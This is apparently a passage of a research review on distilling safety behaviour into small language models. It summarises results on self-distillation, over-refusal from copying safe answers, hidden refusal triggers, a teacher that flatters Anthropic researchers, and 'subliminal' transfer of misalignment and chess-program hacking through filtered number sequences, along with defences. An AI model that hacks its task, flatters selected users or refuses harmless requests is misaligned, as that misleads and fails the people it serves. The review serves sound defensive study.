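In safety self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra help, such as a written safety policy in its prompt. The student sees only the user's request and learns to answer as if it had read the policy too. The teacher and student therefore don't differ in size, vocabulary or model family. But the teacher can teach only what the model can already do with that help.

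*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a strong language model to write harmful requests that violate a given policy, and kept those on which the policy changed the student's behaviour most. The student answered each request without the policy, and a reverse-KL loss pulled its probabilities toward those of a copy of the student that was given the policy.

The table compares this with leaving the policy in the prompt and with fine-tuning on the strong model's safe answers. The first number in each cell is the average attack success rate over four benchmarks. The second is the share of requests the model fully answered on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

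| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.3 / 92.0 | 31.5 / 94.4 | 23.9 / 96.4 |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2 / 68.8 | 19.3 / 85.2 | 7.5 / 82.4 |
| Copying the strong model's safe answers | 5.6 / 73.2 | 8.0 / 81.6 | 3.7 / 80.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7 / 90.0 | 7.0 / 88.8 | 3.0 / 90.4 |

Copying made these students much safer, whereas it had made Zhang and colleagues' students less safe. These students started with far higher attack success rates, mostly because they often complied with requests disguised to get around their safety training, so they had more room to improve. But copying also caused over-refusal, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from fully answering 96% of the harmless requests to 80%. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 3 to 6 points with copying and stayed about the same with self-distillation.

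Copying and self-distillation have almost the same attack success rates, and they differ clearly only on harmless requests. The same difference appeared in finance, where copying cut the share of safe requests that a model fully answered from 99.9% to 85.6%, while self-distillation left it at 99.3%.

Self-distillation also beat the same model with the policy in its prompt on both measures. One possible reason is that the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, so it improves during training. Another is that the training prompts are all harmful, so the loss never directly pulls the student toward the teacher's excessive caution on harmless prompts.

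#### A teacher that refuses everything

*SafeSteer* takes this separation much further. Its teacher is the student with a fixed adjustment added to its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. This adjustment is the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and adding it makes the model refuse almost any request. An ordinary penalty for differing from this teacher could easily make an assistant useless by training it to refuse harmless requests too.

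The method avoids this by applying the reverse-KL loss to only the 50 tokens whose probability the adjustment raises most consistently. These include words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and words that explain one, such as "illegal". Training uses only 100 prompts, all of them harmful.

Average attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 2.9% to 0.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It fell less for two Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. General ability changed by less than a point in all four. The smaller Llama model scored about 4 points lower on mathematics and programming when the loss covered the whole vocabulary than when it covered only part of it.

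The results are sensitive to the choice of tokens. In one variant, *SafeSteer* selected them using text from the unadjusted 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the selected tokens were paragraph breaks, and training raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%. The paper's general tests show that the students still answer ordinary questions, but they include too few harmless requests that sound dangerous to show how the students treat them.

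#### Collapse toward stock refusals

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a serious loss of helpfulness when they gave the teacher a constitution, a written list of safety principles. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, then had other models compare its answers with the original model's. The trained model's win rate was 64.5% for safety but only 25.0% for helpfulness.

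The trained model wrote short, uniform refusals. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and criticised them as abusive, while the trained model said it couldn't help and gave only a brief condemnation. Its answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it was not repeating that text.

Wen and colleagues trace the collapse to the teacher, which wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers when it had the constitution in its prompt. The reverse KL then narrowed the student's answers further. Adding a forward-KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back up to 45.9%, but it lowered the safety win rate to 50.8%, erasing almost all of the safety gain.

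A better remedy was to retrain the teacher first. Wen and colleagues put the constitution in its prompt and fine-tuned it on a mixture of the original model's ordinary answers and safe answers that stronger models wrote and the original model reworded in its own style. Distillation from this teacher produced win rates of 77.8% for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. Part, but not most, of the improvement comes from the new examples, since distillation from a teacher trained on examples without the constitution reached only 62.1% and 62.7%. The retraining also has to be brief. When the teacher made five passes over the data instead of two, the student's safety win rate was 55.7%.

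The same study also combined the distillation signal with a reward for safe and helpful answers, the closest any of these studies comes to anchoring with a reward. But the teacher was no larger than the student, and its signal adjusted the size of the reward for each token instead of acting as a separate penalty.

With the reward alone, the 4-billion-parameter model answered only 52% of the safe requests on one benchmark, down from 95%, but with both the reward and the teacher it answered 97%. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, while an 8-billion-parameter model from another family barely changed either way. A teacher may therefore be able to stop a reward from making a small model refuse too much. The benefit of adding the reward to the teacher is less clear, because the reward raised the main safety score of the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered the scores of the other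 two.

#### Where the teacher's signal goes wrong

A safety teacher's guidance gets worse over a long chain of thought, much as a mathematics teacher's does. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a student begin an answer to a harmful request and then had the safety-prompted teacher finish it. The longer the student's unsafe beginning, the less often the teacher finished the answer safely, so the teacher's probabilities late in such an answer are a poor guide to safe behaviour.

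Much of the signal was also unrelated to safety. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between student and teacher. Liu and colleagues classified 71% of those tokens as irrelevant to safety, reflecting differences in punctuation, common words or confidence. The student and teacher were two copies of the same model with different prompts. A larger model from another family would probably differ from the student in many more such ways, and an ordinary KL penalty would push the student to copy all of them.

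*EOPSA* cuts off the student's answers at a length where the teacher can still usually correct them, and trains on only about 2% of the tokens. Liu and colleagues report that, compared with training on every token, this made models of up to 32 billion parameters safer, preserved more of their reasoning ability and halved the computation needed to generate text.

### Two teachers for two kinds of prompt

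A company may want a small model to combine one model's skill at a task with another's refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which someone has slipped harmful examples into the data for a specialised task. The fine-tuned model does the task well but also complies with harmful requests. To repair it, the researchers used the original aligned model as the teacher on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on task prompts. All the models were the same size, between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

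Despite the paper's title, its loss is a forward KL between the models' probabilities on fixed text from a dataset, not on text the student writes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about on-policy training, but it is a useful test of applying each teacher only where it behaves better, an approach that the reverse-distillation results in mathematics had suggested.

Harmful fine-tuning had raised Llama 2 7B's attack success rate to more than 60%. Repair in the model's normal chat format lowered it to between 2.1% and 2.4%, and the model still wrote database queries about as well as before. Rates for the Qwen and Gemma models also fell, from about 60% to between 5% and 11%. In one comparison, removing the task teacher hardly changed safety but lowered the share of correct queries from 61% to 56%. Only 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful prompts were needed to lower the attack success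 rate to 2.4%.

The repaired Llama 2 was almost as safe as its teacher, the original aligned model, but it had the same weakness outside the chat format. Attacks on the teacher succeeded 1.7% of the time in the chat format and 18.6% with a minimal template, while the repaired model's rates were 2.4% and 19.7%. Guo and colleagues treat this increase as a limit on how robust any such repair can be, although the teacher's rate rose by almost as much.

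## Does the small model learn the behaviour or only its surface?

A small model can match a larger one's wording on familiar prompts without being able to do what the wording implies. One name for this is incoherent imitation. A developer can test for it by looking for three failures:

- The model's answer changes when someone rephrases the question.
- The answer stays the same when the reasons the model gives for it no longer hold.
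- The model asserts things it doesn't know.

Suppose a small model advises against taking two medicines together because they interact. If it gives the same warning and explanation for two medicines that don't interact, it has learned to repeat the warning without learning to judge whether medicines interact. Its KL divergence from the larger model on the first pair could still be close to zero.

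### Style without knowledge

The best-known early study of this problem is Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues' *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

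The models had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, matching ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. With narrower training, on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, the same model scored 27.

The imitation models also wrote less toxic text as they trained on more data, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. So some safe behaviour transferred along with the style. But Gudibande and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can encourage made-up facts, because a student model that doesn't know an answer can learn to guess by writing something that looks like one.

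Later distillation has transferred much more than style. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by having its 671-billion-parameter model R1 write long solutions to a large set of problems, then fine-tuning smaller models on the correct ones. The 7-billion-parameter student scored higher in mathematics than a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. *RLKD* (2025) cites a 32-billion-parameter student that nearly matched OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics and programming after training on 17,000 selected solutions.

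This doesn't really contradict the 2023 result. The newer students trained on data focused on the target skill, as in the successful Natural Questions experiment, and mathematics probably depends less on facts a small model never stored.

There is also some evidence that students learn more than a format. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared which sentences of a solution two models attend to most as they read it. After a 3-billion-parameter student trained on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, one measure of their agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the agreement was there before training.

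### Closer to the teacher but no better at the task

Developers often judge distillation by how far the student's divergence from the teacher has fallen. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, use a simple mathematical model to show how this can mislead. Let t₀ be the correct output for some input, t the teacher's output and s the student's. They define two errors, where E is the average over inputs:

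distillation error = ½ · E[ (t − s)² ]

true error = ½ · E[ (t₀ − s)² ]

If the correct output is 10 and both models give 8, the distillation error is 0 and the true error is 2. In general, the true error exceeds the distillation error by

½ · E[ (t₀ − t)² ] + E[ (t₀ − t)(t − s) ]

The first term is the teacher's error. The second is zero when the student copies the teacher perfectly, so the student then has exactly the teacher's error.

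In the paper's main result, the teacher lacks one of the factors that determine the correct output. As that factor becomes more important, the true error rises, and it rises faster for more complex tasks. The distillation error doesn't change, so a developer who watched only that number would see nothing wrong. Enlarging the student barely narrows the gap between the two errors.

The result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. The models are also tiny networks, not language models. Still, the result suggests a useful way to diagnose a student's errors. If both errors are high, the student probably needs more capacity, and if only the true error is high, it needs a better teacher. In anchoring, a separate reward could also supply what the teacher lacks, but this set-up doesn't include one.

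Divergence can also fall in language models without any benefit. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 904 mathematics problems that the student solved at most three-quarters of the time. Divergence fell during training, but none of five training methods improved the student's score on the 2024 AIME.

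Their explanation is that the teacher continues the student's mistakes instead of correcting them, as with the wrong answer about the ice cubes. The student can therefore match the teacher more closely by getting better at continuing its own mistakes. Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because showing the student a worked solution raised its accuracy by 27 points on problems it didn't always solve. But following a solution is much easier than finding one.

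The evidence that training made the student worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. All five methods lowered the score, but by chance alone five scores would all move in the same direction about 6% of the time. The paper's stronger figure of 0.8% counts three more configurations, one of which used no teacher. The main test also has only 30 questions, and repeating one method with three random seeds gave changes of −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points.

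The same training program did help under other conditions. A 500-million-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems. A 3.8-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size improved from 67% to 74%. That test had only 100 problems, so the gain could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation works when most of the student's text is correct. Their clearest success doesn't fit this conclusion very well, since the 500-million-parameter student got more than half of the test problems wrong before training. R1-Distill-1.5B also learned from its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, on problems that the teacher had failed. Perhaps errors in the student's text do harm only when the teacher tends to continue them, which would depend on the teacher as well as the student.

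### Does the answer follow the evidence?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested whether a student's answers depend on the evidence in its prompt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student to answer questions about scientific papers, using on-policy distillation with a reverse KL and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. For each test question, they edited the paper so that it supported a different answer, and asked the question again.

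| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation | After distillation with paired papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on a paraphrased paper | 48.7% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept its original, correct answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

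Distillation made the student more accurate but less responsive to evidence. The share of answers it wrongly kept rose by about 5 points on questions where it had the weakest preference for the original answer before training, and by about 20 points where it had the strongest. So distillation seems to have strengthened the student's preference for answers it already favoured when it was not shown the paper.

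Ordinary training data does little to prevent this, because when each question comes with only one paper, a student that takes its answer from the paper and one that takes it from memory can behave identically. The last column of the table shows a partial remedy, in which each question comes with two papers that support different answers, and an extra loss pushes the student toward the right answer for each paper. Giving the teacher the exact passage that held the answer lowered the share of wrongly kept answers further, to 14.8%, but someone has to mark those passages first.

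The student passed the paraphrase test on average, although the researchers reworded the papers, not the questions. Averages can also hide inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that a model's overall accuracy stays fairly stable across rephrased questions, while many of its individual answers change. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent, but that training can bring small models up to their level. Neither study is about distillation, so it remains unclear whether students are less consistent than their teachers.

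### Right answers with wrong reasons

A student model's reasoning can get worse while its answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on medical reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. Another model, instructed to ignore tone and style, then checked each step of the student's reasoning for factual errors.

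| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, taking the most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Steps with factual errors, according to the model | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with factual errors, according to a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The clinician checked only 150 steps, and the exact error rates depend on the judge, but every judge found an increase. Even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Keeping only solutions with correct answers, as developers often do, would therefore not remove the problem.

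Accuracy could still rise because choosing among four options takes much less knowledge than explaining the choice correctly, which requires many medical facts. For most of the questions that the student newly got right, the correct option had already been its second most common answer, so a modest shift in probability was enough to move it into first place.

Error rates rose by only 6 to 8 points in students of 14 and 32 billion parameters. A much weaker 7-billion-parameter student improved in both accuracy and reasoning, and errors did not increase on a science test with short explanations. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a student is capable enough to imitate an expert's style but lacks the expert's knowledge.

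These error rates measure whether the student's stated reasons are true, not whether those reasons affect its answers. Another test suggests that the reasoning had at least some effect, because the student's answer became fixed later in the reasoning after distillation than before.

### Does the student know what it doesn't know?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Copying a larger model's confidence is a poor way for a small model to learn this. If the larger model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and reports 90% confidence, a small model that is right 60% of the time has to report 60% to be equally well calibrated.

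Students can also inherit a teacher's poor calibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher averaged 74.5% confidence but 44.7% accuracy on mathematical word problems. A student trained to match its probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Another student learned from a small, well-calibrated classifier that read the teacher's internal activations, and its 35.5% confidence was much closer to its 29.4% accuracy.

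Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied student models that state their confidence in words. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra information, such as a worked solution, so the student could learn the teacher's certainty without the information behind it. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned to use software tools this way, its average stated confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.6%, although its accuracy was 67.6%. The chance that the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%.

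Those figures come from the worst case. The paper concludes that distillation widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its table shows the gap narrowing in all eight comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On science questions, for example, the same model's gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The students were still badly overconfident after distillation, though less than before.

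Zhang and colleagues greatly improved the student's confidence estimates by replacing the teacher's stated confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts at each question. In the tool experiment, this lowered the student's average confidence to 69.9%, very close to its accuracy of 70.6%. A correct answer now got a higher confidence than a wrong one 56% of the time.

Distillation from a larger teacher doesn't always harm calibration. In the medical experiment, the average gap between the student's confidence in its final answers and its accuracy fell from 0.096 to 0.034. But the student used cautious words about as often as before, even though its reasoning contained many more errors.

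Tests of hallucination are less encouraging. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models distilled by fine-tuning alone, including several R1-Distill models, made up facts more often than comparable ordinary models. Models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tended to make up facts less often. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models declined to answer only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended.

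### Which aligned behaviours can a small model absorb?

The studies above used different students and tests, so sorting aligned behaviours by how well they transfer involves some inference. Transfer seems to depend mainly on how much a behaviour relies on the student's own knowledge and judgement.

A fixed response to clear cases is the easiest behaviour to transfer, and there is direct evidence for this. The 2023 imitation models learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT does, and on-policy training from a safe teacher usually made small students safer. Surface imitation may be good enough here, since nearly every request for help with a serious crime should get the same reply. But the refusals can still depend on the prompt template or weaken with later training.

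Telling borderline cases apart is harder because the student has to recognise the difference itself, as in the refusal example with invented numbers. Small models that copied safe answers often refused harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, while safety self-distillation mostly avoided this. So a 3-billion-parameter model can keep distinctions it already makes, but it is less clear that it can learn finer ones from a larger model.

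Two other studies suggest that conditional behaviours can become less specific or disappear when a student model learns from a teacher. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), one teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Its students often described themselves as positive toward AI safety researchers in general, though this is evidence of how they described themselves, not how they acted. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text learned little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could learn much more of it. A KL penalty, which uses the larger model's probabilities, may therefore preserve rare distinctions better than training on its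 answers.

A small model shouldn't copy its sense of what it doesn't know from a larger one. It can learn the habit of stating its confidence, but the numbers have to come from its own successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues found that basing confidence on the model's own results improved calibration even at 600 million parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration as largely untested in small models that act as agents over many steps. Measuring it also takes care. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) cites earlier work in which merely offering "unknown" as an option made models decline questions they could have answered.

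The evidence is mostly indirect for long reasoning about rules, such as working out whether a written policy allows a request. The medical experiment is a close parallel because it also combined a short verdict with a long justification. By analogy, a small model could learn to judge a request correctly while misstating the policy or inventing an exception. A person who reviewed only its explanations could then be misled.

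## What else passes from the larger model to the small one?

A KL penalty pulls the small model toward everything the larger one does, including flaws that nobody has found. Removing bad examples from the training text can fail to prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student model can take on a teacher's preferences, or even its misalignment, from text with no visible trace of them.

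### The number experiment

In the main experiment, the researchers give the teacher a preference with a prompt such as "You love owls". The teacher then continues thousands of sequences of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the prompt, but after fine-tuning it names owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

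In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. The share of answers naming owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, though it varied widely between runs. When the numbers came from a teacher prompted to be malicious, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 29.5%. A Llama model of similar size also picked up the owl preference, naming owls in 17.8% of answers, but only 0.6% of its answers were misaligned.

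The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that had a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when training adjusted all its parameters, but 87% of the time when training adjusted only a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added parameters. With 500,000 sequences, both methods passed on the preference strongly.

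### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about gradients. Let d be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small parameter changes. The trait then shifts the teacher's number outputs by about Jd. A student with the same starting parameters that takes one small step to copy this shift moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

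d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. So the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the training text is about.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, p and q. Its score for "cat" is p + 2q, and its score for the number 7 is 3p + q. Training the teacher to like cats moves its parameters in the direction (1, 2), which also raises its score for 7 by 5. A student that copies the higher score for 7 moves in the direction (3, 1), which raises its score for "cat" by 5. But in a separately trained student, the score for 7 might be 3p − 2q. Copying the teacher would then move the parameters in the direction (3, −2) and lower the score for "cat" by 1.

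The theorem covers only a single training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, to which they added three meaningless outputs. A student with the same initial parameters learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise, and then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

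The student's updates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075 to the direction that would improve digit recognition, where 1 would mean the same direction. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and when Kitkana and Arora removed the small component in that direction from each update, accuracy fell to 10%.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly the same direction on every input, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why traits pass less easily between them.

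A single shift doesn't explain everything that can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The best single shift matched the student on ordinary test inputs, but on inputs that fell between the training values it explained 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%.

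In the same study, a tendency to cheat also passed from teacher to student. The teacher hacked a chess program instead of playing fairly, and students that learned only from its number sequences tried to hack in 58% of games, up from 11%. Students of teachers with random shifts tried to hack in at most 7%.

### How much of a flaw gets through?

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher model's refusals by different amounts and trained student models on its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. The teacher and students were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

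| Strength of the weakening | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the student's increase over the control student divided by the teacher's increase over the unweakened teacher. For Qwen, the ratio rose steadily from 0.32 to 0.61. For Llama, it stayed near zero until the teacher complied with almost everything, then reached 0.25 to 0.32. A mildly flawed teacher may therefore clearly harm one student without measurably harming another.

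König and colleagues didn't test teachers with random shifts, so some of the damage could come from shifting the teacher at all. They also tested only one round of distillation, and small losses might add up over several rounds.

### Does a different teacher protect the student?

Number sequences pass traits poorly between unrelated models. Liu and colleagues tried every teacher-student pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, and trained each student on the quarter of the sequences that it scored as most typical of the trait. Students named owls 7% to 29% of the time when the teacher was the same model, but only 0.8% to 2.1% of the time when it was a different one. When the teacher was malicious, the Qwen student of a Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, while no student taught by a different model did so more than 0.9% of the time.

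Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the possible meanings of "the same model" by using small models that differ in only one or two respects. They trained students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and control students on numbers from teachers without it.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
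|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits transfer much more strongly when the two models share a starting point, but they can transfer without one. Ordinary text may also carry more than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Feng and colleagues cite work that traces this to faint clues in the meaning of the text, which survive filtering.

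### What changes under a KL penalty

A teacher's probabilities can pass more to a student than its text does, as with the refusal triggers described earlier. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained to match its probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never on prompts with men's names. A student trained only on the text reached at most 17%, and needed 4.5 million sequences to do so.

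*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) reports more mixed results for larger teachers with hidden triggers and smaller students of the same family. The prompts included some triggered examples, and Llama and Gemma students learned the triggered refusal almost as well without the teacher. A Qwen student needed the teacher, but learned mostly from the teacher's text.

Tang and colleagues also ran on-policy distillation with a reverse KL, and removed every passage of the students' text that mentioned the animal. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Among the small models compared most closely, students that were the same model as their teacher did not consistently pick up the preference more than students that were a different model. So the protection that separate starting points gave in the number experiment largely disappeared.

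Much of this transfer came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which stay in the penalty even when no animal appears in the text. In a related test with forward KL, the researchers left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss. This sharply reduced transfer when teacher and student were the same model, and almost eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. Different starting weights may therefore block the truly hidden part of the signal but not a preference that is visible in the probabilities.

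The 160-million-parameter model learned little of the preference for bears from any larger model in its family, although it passed its own preference on to models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring for anchoring, but the result concerns only one very small model and one preference.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on misalignment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to give bad medical or sports advice or critiques, then used them as teachers for the original model. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

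| Training method | After training on varied everyday requests | After training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching its probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

When the prompts were everyday requests, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than imitation did, although the student wrote all the text. Removing misaligned replies before each update made no difference in a similar test. Some of the everyday requests were for advice, where the teacher's flaw shows directly in its probabilities, so the maths results are better evidence of a hidden channel. Misalignment was much lower with the maths problems, even though there were about six times as many of them.

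The same study also suggests that anchoring can help. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students, all three methods brought the students back close to the original model's level.

### Easier to learn from, easier to catch something from

A copy of the small model used as a reference has no new traits to pass on, but a larger model does, and the developer has to choose which one to use. In the mathematics experiments, students learned best from teachers made from the students themselves, but hidden traits also pass most easily from those teachers. A much larger model with separate initial parameters may teach less well, but it may also be safer because hidden traits would pass from it less easily.

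The evidence supports this trade-off when students train on text, but it is weaker when they train under a KL penalty. In that case, a developer who picks an unrelated model may lose some of the benefit without gaining much protection. Visible flaws can pass to the student whether or not the models are related. In one case, students copied a safer model's answers and became easier to misuse. None of these studies measured both sides of the trade-off. Doing so would require planting a flaw in several well-behaved teachers, some related to the student and some not, and measuring how much of the good behaviour and the flaw each student learns.

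Many small models are derived from their teachers. Mistral, for example, made its Ministral 3 models by pruning a larger one. A pruned student keeps some of the larger model's parameters, so the gradient argument may partly apply, and the student may inherit a flaw before distillation begins. None of the experiments above used a pruned student.

### Finding and removing hidden traits

One defence adds a KL penalty that keeps the student close to its own starting copy. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, made this penalty strong during the first pass through the data and then reduced it to zero. They trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths reasoning from teachers that favoured a particular animal. The average probability of naming the animal rose by 0.9 percentage points with the penalty and 3.3 without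 it, while maths accuracy rose by nearly the same amount (22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without). Applying the penalty late worked less well.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In the digit experiment, a similar penalty lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that a higher β in DPO strengthened the transfer of a hidden preference. For each β, they used the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so they measured the worst case, not the effect of adding a penalty to an otherwise unchanged run. Still, a developer can't assume that staying close to the original model keeps hidden traits out.

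Liu and colleagues' method limits the student's movement only in the direction of a particular trait, so the trait must be known. It cut the share of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. An ordinary KL penalty that achieved the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

Unknown traits are the harder problem. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, report that they could identify the trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tune copies of one model on several kinds of text from the same teacher and look for the change that all the copies share. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

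S⁻¹ · (average parameter change)

where S measures how much the changes vary between copies. Suppose a trait moves every copy by about 1, with a variance of 0.01, and maths skill moves them by 5 on average, with a variance of 9. If the two vary independently, the method gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of about 0.6. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without knowing what they were, and removed them with almost no effect on other tasks.

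The method always returns some direction, so a person has to amplify it in the model and see what changes. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to what the student is supposed to learn. In anchoring, the larger model's good behaviour is itself a trait that may affect everything it writes, so the estimate could mix the refusals a developer wants with a flaw.

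## How should a small aligned model be built and tested for deployment?

Several companies train their small models with help from larger ones. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes an early version, in which the smaller models learned to match a larger model's probability for every possible next token. Three later reports show how the practice has developed: Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Mistral's *Ministral 3*, and Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

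| Family | Teacher of the small models | What the student learned from | Where alignment came in | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | A 32B or 235B Qwen3 model | The teacher's text, then its token probabilities on the student's own text | Through the distillation itself | None among the listed post-training tests |
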